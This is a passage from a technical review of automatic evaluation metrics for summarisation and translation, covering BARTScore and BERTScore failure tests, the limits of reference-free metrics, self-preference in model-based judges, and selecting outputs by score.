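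Adding three unmatched words to the end of a 40-word summary lowers its ROUGE precision by only 7%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation.

Ramprasad and Wallace did not test BERTScore or BARTScore, but one of their other edits suggests a problem for BARTScore. When they added a random sentence from the source to an inaccurate summary, most of the metrics they tested gave it a much higher score, even though the false statement was still there. BARTScore's faithfulness direction would probably do the same, because it averages over tokens. If a summary scores −1.38 and someone adds a copied passage of equal length that scores −0.37, the new average is about −0.87.

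GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that the researchers prompted to rate factual consistency, was the least affected by added phrases and harmless rewording. But when the source contradicted well-known facts, it sometimes rated a summary that was true in the real world above one that matched the source. This happened in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate. A prompted judge may be a useful second check on BARTScore for most news, but less reliable for fiction or for facts that have changed since its training.

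An unrelated sentence can get a fairly high BERTScore if it is typical enough. Caglayan and colleagues gave thousands of photographs the same caption, "A pizza is sitting on top of a table", which scored 0.373, while a strong captioning system scored 0.628. On a set of videos, one fixed sentence scored 0.500 and a trained system 0.605. The researchers chose these sentences to maximise BLEU, so a search that maximised BERTScore might find ones that score higher. But captions are short and repetitive, and one fixed news summary would probably score much lower.

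### From damaged text to real summaries

This artificial damage proves that a weakness exists, but not that a summariser will ever exploit it. Few systems would write the same four words 30 times or submit a whole article, and a simple check would catch both. Truncation is more worrying because ordinary causes, such as a limit on output length, can cut a summary short. Wrong numbers and names are also plausible errors, and a length check cannot find them.

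He and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic errors cover real ones poorly. They present their tests as a complement to correlation studies, not as a reason to give up neural metrics. BLEU passed all their translation tests, yet neural metrics correlate better with human ratings of translations. A metric that detects every kind of damage can still rank ordinary outputs badly, because ranking them also requires recognising good paraphrases.

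A metric that passes the planned tests can still miss other errors. A program written by He and colleagues searches for damage that BERTScore overlooks. At each step, it tries deleting or replacing each token and keeps the edit that leaves BERTScore highest. When run on translations, it found errors that the planned tests had missed. Changing "seven" co-workers to "eight" raised one score by 0.28%, and changing "He" to "They" raised another by 0.17%. Scores from several other metrics dropped sharply on the altered translations.

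Such edits no longer fooled BERTScore when the team turned them into general rules and applied them to the whole dataset. Each edit worked only in particular sentences. A test that applies one kind of damage everywhere and averages the results can miss such weaknesses, which a program can find by comparing many versions of one sentence.

He and colleagues recommend combining metrics so that each covers the others' weaknesses. Adding ROUGE-2 or ROUGE-L to BERTScore's F1 would not reveal a missing ending, because all three failed the truncation test, but adding BERTScore's recall would. BERTScore's precision reveals a copied article, and BERTScore or a simple count of repeated phrases reveals the repetition that BARTScore rewards. Reporting these scores side by side is better than averaging them, because in an average a rise in one score can offset a sharp fall in another.

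## The argument that a metric cannot see past its own model

Damage tests can reveal particular faults that a metric misses. In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) raise a more general objection to all reference-free metrics, which grade a text from its source alone. They argue that such a metric is itself a text generator, so a high score mainly shows that a system's output resembles what the metric's own model would write. They conclude that nobody should use these metrics to measure progress in translation or summarisation.

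### From metric to summariser

A program that writes summaries has two parts. The first is a function that takes a source and a possible summary and returns a number, such as the summary's log-probability. The second is a search procedure that looks for the summary with the highest number. If x is the source and s is the scoring function:

output(x) = the text y that gives the highest s(x, y)

A reference-free metric also takes a source and a summary and returns a number, so we can use it as s and get a summariser by searching for the text with the highest score. The search may be very slow, because there are far too many possible texts to score them all. But some text gets the highest score, and no summariser can beat it on that metric. A reference-based metric can't be used this way because it also needs the human-written reference, which a summariser doesn't have when it writes.

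In BARTScore's faithfulness direction, the metric and the summariser are nearly the same. The BART model trained on CNN/DailyMail can do both jobs, and it writes summaries by searching for text with a high log-probability. Another system may write summaries that readers prefer, but it will lose points wherever it uses words to which BART assigns a lower probability.

The argument so far doesn't prove that the highest-scoring summary is bad. A perfect metric would give the best summary its highest score. A person who grades summaries after reading only the article also fits the definition of a reference-free metric, and few people would call those grades worthless. The objection matters only if the text the model scores highest differs from the one readers would choose.

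### What the average log-probability rewards

For a metric based on probabilities, one can work out exactly what raises a system's score. Suppose that, for a given article, a summariser writes summary y with probability q(y), while the evaluator model gives it probability p(y). The summariser's expected log-probability is then:

Σ q(y) × log p(y) = −H(q) − KL(q‖p)

H(q) is the entropy of the summariser's output, −Σ q(y) × log q(y). It is zero if the summariser always writes the same text, and it grows as the output becomes more varied. KL(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q(y) × log [q(y) / p(y)]. It measures how far q is from p, and is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. If we write out both terms, the parts containing log q(y) cancel and leave the left-hand side.

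Neither term measures any aspect of quality that the evaluator model's distribution, p, does not already reflect. A summariser can raise its score by becoming more like the evaluator model or by becoming less varied. The highest-scoring strategy is always to write the single text to which the evaluator model assigns the highest probability.

An invented example has three possible summaries, to which the evaluator model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

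| Summariser | Probability of each summary | Entropy | Divergence | Expected log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent writer | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.27 | −1.30 |
| Copy of the evaluator model | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.03 | 0 | −1.03 |
| Always the first summary | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

Suppose readers like the third summary best. The independent writer produces it most often and gets the lowest score in the table. Producing it every time would lower the score further, to −1.61. The last summariser has the largest divergence from the evaluator model, but it scores highest because it always writes the model's first choice.

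BARTScore averages the log-probabilities of tokens instead of adding them, and this can change which text scores highest, as it did with the copied articles in the damage tests. The split into entropy and divergence doesn't hold exactly for averages. The conclusion still holds, because a system's expected score is a weighted average of the scores of its possible outputs and so can't exceed the highest of them.

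There is some evidence that the most probable text is often not the best. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowd workers rated machine-written responses on a five-point scale. Ratings generally rose with a response's log-probability up to about −58 and then fell. Extremely probable texts tended to be repetitive or nonsensical, a pattern the paper calls the "likelihood trap". The effect may be milder for summaries, because the source article restricts what a good summary can contain. However, BARTScore gave summaries higher scores when their last four words were repeated 30 times.

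### Three ways to search for a high score

Deutsch and colleagues tested whether simple searches could find high-scoring outputs for three reference-free metrics:

- Prism-src is Prism used without a reference, and is the closest of the three to BARTScore.
- COMET-QE turns the source sentence and the translation into vectors, and predicts a quality rating from them. Its training data are human ratings of translations.
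- QuestEval grades summaries. It writes questions and answers from both the article and the summary, then checks how many of the questions get the same answer from the other text. It can also give more weight to questions that a CNN/DailyMail reference would be likely to answer, and the experiments used this option.

The translation tests used systems from the 2019 WMT competition, and the summary tests used SummEval and REALSumm.

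Prism-src's evaluator model is a translator, so the team could search it directly with beam search, which builds a text token by token and keeps only the most probable partial versions. For QuestEval, they built summaries greedily from whole article sentences, each time adding the one that raised the score most, until the summary reached a set length. The third method, reranking, works with any of the metrics. An ordinary system produces several candidates by beam search, and the program keeps the one the metric scores highest. The candidates came from BART for summaries and from Facebook's competition system for translations.

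These searches produced the highest-scoring output in every language pair and on both summary datasets, often by a wide margin. For German to English, the best competition entry scored 0.347 on COMET-QE, and reranking reached 0.478. None of the methods needed a reference or further training.

Other metrics did not show a similar gain in quality. Translations found by searching directly for high Prism-src scores were only about average by BLEURT, a learned metric that compares translations with human references. On REALSumm, the summaries built to maximise QuestEval had some of the lowest ROUGE-2 scores.

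Two German sentences show how a translation can be wrong and still score well. One says that a man is not ill but has "einen mächtigen Kater". "Kater" can mean a tomcat or a hangover, and the reference correctly translates the phrase as "quite a hangover". The search on Prism-src produced "one powerful cat". This translation scored −0.4 and the reference −1.6, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.20.

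The other sentence contains the idiom "mit Mann und Maus", which means using everything one has. The search produced the literal translation "And defended with man and mouse against Mainz", which again scored −0.4. The human version, "And threw everything they had into our defense", scored −4.8. A translator who understands the idiom must depart from the literal wording, and every unexpected word lowers the score.

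### Human references that score below machine outputs

Many competition systems also scored above the human references, although nobody had optimised them for these metrics. For German to English, only one system had a lower Prism-src score than the reference translations. Nearly all the summarisers in SummEval and REALSumm scored above the references on QuestEval. The pattern was weaker for COMET-QE.

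Deutsch and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. Prism-src's model was trained on the same kind of data as the translation systems it scored. QuestEval's question weights came from CNN/DailyMail, on which the summarisers were also trained. Models with similar training make similar mistakes and probably rely on similar cues, which a human writer need not follow. COMET-QE, by contrast, was trained on human ratings, including ratings of human translations. By this reasoning, the version of BARTScore trained on CNN/DailyMail should behave more like Prism-src and QuestEval than like COMET-QE.

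The evidence from summaries is weaker than that from translations. Deutsch and colleagues assume that human references are very likely better than machine outputs, but SummEval's experts found the CNN/DailyMail references less coherent than BART's summaries. A metric that ranks those references below many systems may therefore be partly right. For the same reason, a low ROUGE-2 score on such data is only a rough sign of a bad summary.

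### Scoring against the metric's own best output

The team also tested whether scoring systems with a reference-free metric is roughly equivalent to comparing their outputs with the text that metric scores highest. To do this, they used the outputs found by their searches as references, called pseudo-references. They scored every system against these with an ordinary reference-based metric, then correlated the results with the systems' original reference-free scores. The table gives average system-level Pearson correlations.

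| Reference-free metric and search | Reference-based metrics used with the pseudo-references |
|---|---|
| Prism-src, direct search | BERTScore 0.95, BLEURT 0.86, BLEU 0.85 |
| Prism-src, reranking | BERTScore 0.92, BLEURT 0.84, BLEU 0.83 |
| COMET-QE, reranking | BERTScore 0.92, BLEU 0.88, BLEURT 0.83 |
| QuestEval, greedy extraction | QAEval 0.88, ROUGE-2 0.84, BERTScore 0.74 |
| QuestEval, reranking | QAEval 0.86, ROUGE-2 0.77, BERTScore 0.49 |

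Deutsch and colleagues emphasise the figures of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.88. They conclude that a system whose output is better than the pseudo-reference will lose points for its improvements, because those improvements differ from the pseudo-reference.

Some of the averaged correlations were weak. For French to German, the correlation between Prism-src and BLEURT with pseudo-references was only 0.16. For QuestEval with reranking, the BERTScore figure was 0.78 on REALSumm but 0.19 on SummEval. The high QAEval correlations may also be partly due to QAEval and QuestEval both using questions to evaluate summaries.

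These correlations also don't prove equivalence, because two measures that both track quality will agree with each other even if neither depends on the other. Prism-src might agree with BERTScore nearly as well when BERTScore uses human references. Isolating the agreement due to resemblance would require comparing that correlation with the one for pseudo-references, but the reported figures cover only pseudo-references.

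### A different limit for BERTScore

The argument does not apply to BERTScore in its usual form, because the reference brings in information from outside the model. If the reference has "hangover", a translation with "cat" loses some credit, even if the evaluator model would also have misread the German "Kater". An exact copy of the reference scores highest, but a summariser cannot search for one because it has no access to the reference.

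BERTScore can detect only the differences between texts that its embeddings preserve. Suppose that a reference of 15 tokens contains "3 June", and that "June" and "July" have a similarity of 0.95. If a candidate copies the reference but changes "June" to "July", its recall falls by 0.05 / 15, or about 0.003, ignoring any effect on neighbouring words. Three harmless changes of wording that each lower a similarity from 1 to 0.90 would lower it by 0.02, so BERTScore would penalise them more than the wrong month, even though the reference contains the right one.

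A reference is also only one of many acceptable summaries. A summary of the Norby article could reasonably mention the rusted supports or the shopkeepers' request, but the invented reference contains neither. *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation* (Agrawal, Foster and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which the same metric ranked systems differently when given different correct references. A summary better than the reference will score below a copy of it, just as a summary better than the one BART rates most probable may score lower on BARTScore.

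Deutsch and colleagues prefer the limit set by a reference because it at least pushes systems towards human writing, which they call the goal of text generation research. They recommend spending money on references instead of developing reference-free metrics. That advice suits a dataset with good references better than it suits CNN/DailyMail, and it fits poorly with the finding that readers preferred GPT-3's news summaries to those of systems that scored higher against the references.

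### BERTScore with the source as the reference

BERTScore can lose its protection from the argument if the source article replaces the reference. Bao, Tu and colleagues (2023) made this change in *DocAsRef* and kept the formula the same. The table shows summary-level Spearman correlations between human ratings and BERTScore F1, computed with RoBERTa-large.

| Human rating | Compared with the reference | Compared with the source |
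|---|---|---|
| SummEval: consistency | 0.088 | 0.308 |
| SummEval: relevance | 0.301 | 0.401 |
| SummEval: coherence | 0.321 | 0.416 |
| SummEval: fluency | 0.139 | 0.241 |
| Newsroom: informativeness | 0.149 | 0.689 |
| Newsroom: coherence | 0.185 | 0.663 |

Every figure rises. Bao and colleagues also tried other models and found that the best versions scored close to two judges based on GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. For coherence, BERTScore's precision reached 0.471 and the better judge reached 0.470. For consistency, the best BERTScore version, which used DeBERTa trained on MNLI, reached 0.399 and the better judge reached 0.432. But the best version differed from one rating to the next, and a user without human ratings would have to pick one in advance.

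The large gain on Newsroom probably has little to do with embeddings. Newsroom references can be as short as one sentence, which makes them a poor standard. When Bao and colleagues also used ROUGE-1 recall to score summaries against the source, its correlation with informativeness rose from 0.105 to 0.744, close to BERTScore recall's 0.750. Used this way, ROUGE-1 recall measures how much of the article's vocabulary the summary contains, so it tends to favour long summaries. On SummEval, the same change lowered ROUGE-1's correlation with relevance from 0.250 to 0.128, so BERTScore gained something there that word counting did not.

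Bao and colleagues suggest that the model's attention mechanism, which controls how much each token influences the others' vectors, already picks out the important words in the article. A summary with irrelevant material would then have vectors less similar to the article's. Copying may be a simpler explanation for part of the gain. Copied sentences match the source closely, and many SummEval systems copied heavily and so were seldom wrong. All the tests used news, so neither explanation has support from other kinds of text.

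When the source article is used as the reference, no search is needed to find the highest-scoring output, because it is the article itself. Its vectors are identical to the reference's, so precision, recall and F1 all equal 1. The article is useless as a summary, yet using it as the reference improves the metric's agreement with human ratings of ordinary summaries. A metric can therefore give its top score to a useless summary and still usefully rank the outputs that systems normally produce.

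### Wrong at the top, or wrong throughout

Deutsch and colleagues make two claims that need different evidence. The stronger claim is that the best text does not get the highest score from a reference-free metric, so maximising the score leads away from that text. The other is that rankings of ordinary systems are also misleading, because the metric unfairly favours systems that resemble its evaluator model.

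The evidence for the first claim is good but incomplete. Apart from the mistranslations, it comes from BLEURT, ROUGE and similar metrics, which have their own faults. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that people should have judged the optimised outputs, but a fair comparison required rating the other systems' outputs again, which was too expensive.

A later study of translation, *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024), included human ratings of translations chosen with reference-free metrics. Each metric selected one of 128 translations by Gemini 1.0 Pro, a 2023 model from Google. Raters did not generally find the chosen translations better than the model's ordinary output. For English to Malayalam, they rated those chosen with MetricX-QE significantly worse than the ordinary output, although other neural metrics scored them higher. Only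 one person rated each translation, and earlier human studies had found that selection by a metric helped. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that it helped by improving fluency, which newer models no longer lack.

Deutsch and colleagues did not test BARTScore, but the first claim should still apply to its faithfulness direction, which uses the same kind of calculation as Prism-src. The copied articles and repeated phrases from the damage tests are examples of bad summaries with high BARTScores.

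The evidence on the second claim is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues tested whether a larger version of Prism, with 1.8 billion parameters, favours systems whose output resembles its own. They had the model translate the test sentences, then measured how much each competing system's output overlapped with its translations. If resemblance distorted the rankings, the metric should have ranked the closest system higher than human judges did, and the most distant one lower. The metric made mistakes in both directions, and the researchers found no evidence of a strong bias.

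In reply, Deutsch and colleagues accept that Agrawal and colleagues found no harm to the rankings, but maintain that their own correlations show the bias exists. Both findings can be true, because a preference for similar text may be real but too small to change the order of systems that differ widely in quality. In their 2025 survey, Ito and colleagues discuss the two papers together and call for further investigation.

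The reassuring result may not carry over to BARTScore. Agrawal and colleagues point out that their evaluator model was unlike most of the systems it scored, probably because it was trained on many languages at once. If none of the systems was very similar to it, the test had little chance of finding a bias. On SummEval, by contrast, BART is one of the systems that BARTScore scores, and the rest were built for the same CNN/DailyMail data.

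### Judging text better than the model can write

In the same study, a metric built on a mediocre translation model often ranked better systems correctly, which would not be possible if it only measured resemblance to its own model. The model's own translations ranked around the middle of the competition by BLEU for most language pairs. Human judges found a significant difference between the two systems in 885 pairs, and the metric showed a significant difference in the same direction for 88% of them, without using references. BLEU, which used references, did so for 87%. However, the reference-free metric scored the wrong system significantly higher in 61 pairs, compared with 37 for BLEU.

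Judging a text can be easier than writing it. A translator has to come up with the phrase "quite a hangover", but a model grading it only has to give it a higher probability than worse attempts. The model's own search is also imperfect when it generates text, so another system may write something to which the model gives a higher probability than anything that search found. The rule that no system can beat the metric's model applies to the best text that exists under the metric, not to the text the model writes in practice.

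The example with three summaries shows why a metric that gives its highest score to the wrong summary can still get other rankings right. The third summary, which readers like best, has a log-probability of −1.61. A garbled text to which the evaluator model gives a probability of 0.0001 has a log-probability of −9.21, so the metric correctly scores a system that writes the third summary far above one that writes garbled text. But among the three good summaries, it wrongly ranks the readers' favourite last.

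The objection matters more as summarisers improve. When weak and strong systems are compared, most pairs are easy to rank, and resemblance to the evaluator model has little influence. Among strong systems whose summaries are all accurate, much of the difference in the probability the evaluator assigns may come from style. There is little evidence from closely matched systems, and Agrawal and colleagues tested translations from 2019, not summaries by current models.

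Training on human ratings may help, but it doesn't remove the problem. COMET-QE showed less bias against human translations, but reranking still raised COMET-QE scores well above those of every competition entry. Human ratings of ordinary translations train a metric to tell those translations apart, but give it less guidance on unusual texts that a search may find.

Deutsch and colleagues don't recommend abandoning reference-free scores. They see no obvious benefit from adding a reference when measuring faithfulness, for example, because faithfulness is a relation between a summary and its source. They suggest using such scores to diagnose how a system behaves, rather than trying to maximise them. Under that advice, a low BARTScore would be a reason to read the summaries, but a small rise would not prove that the summariser had improved.

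### When the metric and the summariser improve together

Yuan and colleagues, who welcome the connection between generator and metric, hope that metrics and systems will "co-evolve".

Some evidence from translation supports this argument. When Agrawal and colleagues enlarged the evaluator model from 473 million to 1.8 billion parameters, its average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.808 to 0.883. For English to German, a competition-grade translator used as the evaluator reached a correlation of 0.913, compared with 0.730 for a smaller multilingual translator and 0.806 for BLEU. The competition-grade translator was similar to the competition's winning entry, so closeness to a leading system did not prevent good rankings for this one language pair.

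A stronger model would translate "Kater" correctly as "hangover" and grade the translation correctly too. But if a summariser and its metric always come from the same model, each improvement removes errors from both at once. The remaining errors are the ones they still share, which the score is least likely to reveal.

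## Experiments on whether evaluators favour text from their own model

BARTScore scores text by the probability BART assigns to it, so it might overrate summaries that BART generated. He et al. tested this by rebuilding the metric on four models, two sizes of BART and two of T5. They trained all four to summarise CNN/DailyMail articles, generated summaries with each, and used every model to score every set in the faithfulness direction, which uses no reference. The table gives the average log-probabilities, with a column for each evaluator and a final column for a reference-based version of BARTScore.

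| Summaries by | Scored by BART-base | Scored by BART-large | Scored by T5-small | Scored by T5-base | Reference-based BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | −0.270 | −0.357 | −0.359 | −0.335 | −3.790 |
| BART-large | −0.361 | −0.278 | −0.397 | −0.344 | −3.762 |
| T5-small | −0.367 | −0.390 | −0.227 | −0.331 | −3.847 |
| T5-base | −0.392 | −0.389 | −0.362 | −0.226 | −3.786 |

Every model gives its own summaries the highest score. When BART-base is the evaluator, its own summaries score −0.270 and T5-base's score −0.392. When T5-base is the evaluator, its own summaries score −0.226 and BART-base's score −0.335. The ranking of these two summarisers therefore reverses depending on which of them the metric uses.

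He et al. add that the bias extends to other sizes of the same model, but the table supports this only weakly. BART-large scores BART-base clearly above both T5 models. BART-base and T5-base favour the other size of their own model by only 0.006 and 0.004, and T5-small scores BART-base slightly above T5-base.

The reference-based evaluator is a BART model further trained on paraphrases, and it uses the human summary instead of the article. It scores BART-large only 0.024 above T5-base, whereas the lead is 0.111 when BART-large is the evaluator and has no reference. It also ranks the four summarisers in the same order as a separate measure of how well each model predicts the human summaries. The results don't include a reference-based T5 evaluator, so BART-large's small lead could reflect either better summaries or some remaining self-preference.

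A second experiment used three sizes of GPT-2 to continue Wikipedia paragraphs and scored the results by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of minus the average log-probability, so lower is better. With the smallest GPT-2 as evaluator, its own text scored 21.1 and the largest model's text scored 24.4. With the largest as evaluator, the smallest model's text scored 22.9 and its own scored 15.0. OPT-2.7b, a bigger model from outside the GPT-2 family, produced the same ranking as the largest GPT-2, with scores of 24.2 and 17.2. Larger models usually write better, which is some reason, independent of these scores, to think the smallest model's ranking is wrong. The models that generated the text had also had extra training that the evaluators lacked, so the preference does not require the generator and evaluator to be identical.

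### Self-preference or better summaries

A model usually generates text by searching for high-probability output, so its own summaries are almost certain to score well when that model scores them, whatever their quality. The favoured model may also be the better summariser.

Having each model grade the other helps with the second problem. If model A's summaries were just better than model B's, both evaluators should score them higher. Write s_A(B) for the score that A gives to B's summaries, and compare the two evaluators' preferences:

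D = [s_A(A) − s_A(B)] − [s_B(A) − s_B(B)]

If both evaluators respond equally to quality, a difference in quality adds about the same amount to both brackets and cancels out. With BART-base as A and T5-base as B, the first bracket is 0.122 and the second is −0.109, so D is 0.231. Quality alone therefore can't explain the table. But D doesn't show which evaluator is wrong. If readers preferred BART-base's summaries, BART-base would have ranked the pair correctly and T5-base wrongly.

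Researchers need an independent measure of quality to tell whether a model favours its own summaries or those summaries are better. A good experiment would compare a model's summaries with others of similar length that readers rated equally good, and check whether the model still scored its own higher. He et al. had no human ratings of these summaries and made no claim about which model was better.

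### Twenty evaluators

Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, ran a larger test of the same kind. They used each of 20 models both to write summaries and to score them. The evaluators were six versions of BARTScore, seven of T5Score, six of GPTScore and one built on a commercial model from Cohere. The BART and T5 models differed in size and in whether they had been trained to summarise CNN/DailyMail, XSum or neither. Each model summarised 500 articles from each dataset, and every evaluator scored the summaries with and without references.

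Evaluators tended to give higher scores to summaries from their own model, especially when the size and training data also matched. T5 evaluators also favoured T5 summarisers in general, and BART evaluators favoured BART ones. The pattern was much stronger without references, as one would expect, because an evaluator given the article rather than a reference calculates the same probability that guided the writing of the summary.

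Liu and colleagues rescaled each evaluator's scores so that its lowest became 0 and its highest became 1. This puts the 20 evaluators on the same scale but hides how strong each preference is, because an evaluator whose raw scores barely differ still ends up with scores from 0 to 1.

Shared training data sometimes affected scores more than a shared model family did. T5 evaluators trained on XSum scored summaries from an XSum-trained BART above those from plain T5, even when the articles came from CNN/DailyMail. Models trained on XSum learn to write one-sentence summaries, so these evaluators may have given higher scores to summaries that resembled their training data in length and style.

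When used without a reference, most BARTScore and GPTScore versions gave longer summaries higher scores, except for those trained on XSum. T5 evaluators tended to give shorter summaries higher scores, and they scored Cohere's long ones low. Plain BART and Cohere produced the longest summaries, followed by BART trained on CNN/DailyMail. Length therefore seems to explain why GPTScore gave high scores to BART, an unrelated model, and may partly explain why BART evaluators favoured BART summaries.

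The scores are averages over tokens, so the cause must be the content of the longer summaries. Copying is a plausible explanation, since plain BART has not been trained to summarise and may repeat long stretches of the article.

### Agreement with human ratings

To check whether the favoured summaries were better, Liu and colleagues also scored summaries that people had already rated. They used the summaries by BART, T5 and GPT-2 from SummEval, and 100 summaries each by BART and GPT-3 from the RoSE benchmark. No evaluator agreed strongly with the human raters. Spearman correlations ranged from 0.150 to 0.488 on RoSE, where the evaluators used reference summaries, and from −0.174 to 0.550 on SummEval, where they did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that self-preference may contribute to these low correlations, but they draw no firm conclusion from so few systems.

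The SummEval correlations for BART are well below those Yuan and colleagues first published, although both papers used a ready-made BART-large trained on CNN/DailyMail.

| SummEval rating | BART, as first published | BART, three systems | T5-small, three systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.448 | 0.171 | 0.208 |
| Consistency | 0.382 | 0.255 | 0.547 |
| Fluency | 0.356 | 0.156 | 0.501 |
| Relevance | 0.356 | 0.157 | 0.415 |

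The choice of summaries explains much of the drop in metric performance on coherence. In the ratings collected by Fabbri and colleagues, average coherence ranges from 2.28 to 4.18 across the full dataset, but only from 3.63 to 4.18 among the three systems. Without the clearly incoherent systems, a metric has fewer easy distinctions to get right.

This doesn't explain consistency, on which BART averages 4.94, T5 4.93 and GPT-2 3.40. That spread is nearly as wide as in the full dataset, and T5-small reaches a correlation of 0.547 on the same summaries. Self-preference could be responsible only if it was large. Raters scored BART and T5 almost equally, so placing BART above T5 barely lowers the correlation as long as both stay above GPT-2. If BART and T5 count as tied, the order BART, T5, GPT-2 has a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the human averages, compared with 0 for the order BART, GPT-2,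 T5. BARTScore would have to score many of T5's summaries as low as GPT-2's to lose much agreement with the raters. A difference in calculation may also contribute, since pooling all summaries gives a different figure from averaging over articles.

### When the judge writes a verdict

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found signs of self-preference in large language models acting as judges. They found this even though a judge that writes its verdict gives its own summary no automatic advantage, because the score is no longer the probability of the summary itself.

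The experiments used 1,000 articles each from XSum and CNN/DailyMail, with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as both writers and judges. Each judge compared its own summary with one from another model or a person, without knowing the sources, and saw every pair in both orders. The self-preference score was the average probability of a vote for its own summary. For each pair of models, the two scores added up to more than 1. In an invented example, GPT-4 votes for its own summary over GPT-3.5's with a probability of 0.7. If GPT-3.5 agreed, it would vote for its own summary with a probability of 0.3. By the same reasoning as with D, a probability above 0.3 would mean that the two judges disagree, each in favour of its own summary.

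Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%. Llama 2's choices depended mostly on position, so they are poor evidence of whether it favours its own summaries.

Panickssery and colleagues think that models judging summaries favour their own because they can recognise them. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Training on summaries of 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and across the trained versions, self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition. On XSum, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. On CNN/DailyMail, the labels had no clear effect. The researchers describe their evidence that recognition causes self-preference as initial, and say they did not control for the quality of the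 summaries.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the effect of labels from that of writing style by having judges score selections rather than written text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a selection. At matched quality, labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, even when the label was false. Hiding the author's name is therefore an easy precaution, but it may not be enough for summaries, because their style remains visible.

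Judges might also favour their own outputs because the wording is more predictable to them, which would make them similar to BARTScore. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by sorting outputs by their perplexity under each judge. Judges' own outputs mostly fall in the quarter with the lowest perplexity. Within that quarter, the self-preference ratio, where 1 means no preference, was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark but only 1.03 on a health benchmark. Predictable wording may therefore explain most of the effect on the health benchmark but leave much of it unexplained on the coding benchmark.

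### Controlling for quality

A judge may score its own answers above those of other models because it is biased or because its answers are better. To separate the two, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes subtracting a "gold" score, which stands for the answer's true quality, from the judge's score for its own answer. However, a positive difference doesn't prove that the judge favours its own text, because a hard question may lead it to overrate a bad answer, whoever wrote it.

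Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, correct for this. They take cases where the judge's own answer is the worse of two and measure how likely the judge is to vote for it. They replace the judge's answer with an equally inferior one from another model and measure again. They count only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

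On a set of general instructions, Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own worse answer with an average probability of 37.6%, only 4.9 percentage points more than for other models' worse answers. For Gemma-2-9B, the probability was 43.5% and the difference was much larger, at 22.9 points. The three smallest Qwen models showed almost no difference. In reruns of four earlier studies, about half of the results remained statistically significant. These results are a safer guide than the paper's headline figure of 89.6%, which is described inconsistently in the abstract and introduction. There was also little evidence that having the judge reason step by step before voting reduces the bias.

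One of the four reruns repeated the summarisation experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, using GPT-5 to decide which summary was really better. This is closer to the design needed than either BARTScore study. But GPT-5 comes from the same developer as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so it is not a fully independent check on them. Most of the judges in the reruns are also models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

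### Judges from other model families

A judge from a different model family can't favour its own output, but it may still favour text similar to its own. For example, T5 evaluators trained on XSum favoured summaries from BART trained on XSum, even though T5 and BART are from different families. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges still favoured models from their own family after the results were adjusted for quality. It also cites a study in which judges favoured models that behaved similarly to them.

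In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, an opinion paper about search systems, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) suggest reserving one family of models for evaluation. They warn that bias may still persist, because different models learn from much of the same text. They prefer a majority vote among several judges, excluding any judge related to the system being tested. For BARTScore, He and colleagues advise against grading a summariser with its own underlying model, and recommend adding reference-based scores when the systems come from different families.

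Taking a vote among several evaluator models cannot correct a preference that they all share. In the experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, every evaluator favoured its own summaries most strongly when the alternatives were written by humans. The human-written summaries may really have been worse, as SummEval's experts found on CNN/DailyMail, but only human readers could determine whether they were.

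## What happens when outputs are selected by their score

A summariser can get higher scores without further training. Most generators can choose their words partly at random, so running one several times on the same article produces different summaries. A program can then score them and keep the highest-scoring one. If the scores reflect real differences in quality, that summary should be better than a typical one, but it may also be the one that the metric overrates most.

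Translation researchers have studied this kind of selection much more than summarisation researchers have, so most of the human ratings concern translated sentences.

### Reranking with a reference-free score

If x is the source, y₁ … yₙ are the candidates and s is a reference-free metric, such as BARTScore's faithfulness direction, the rule is:

selected summary = the yᵢ with the highest s(x, yᵢ)

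Deutsch, Dror and Roth used this rule when they reranked translations with COMET-QE. Reranking can only select texts that the summariser produces, but a larger set of samples is more likely to contain a rare fault. Suppose one summary in 100 has a fault that the metric overrates enough to rank that summary first. A set of four samples will include such a summary about 4% of the time, and a set of 128 about 72% of the time.

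*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a theoretical paper, also cites a limit on how much this kind of selection can change a system's output. With n samples, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected outputs and the ordinary ones is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for four samples and 3.86 for 128. The limit does not show whether the change is an improvement, and even a small shift can favour a bad output that was already fairly common. But an error that raises every candidate's score equally does no harm, because it leaves their order unchanged.

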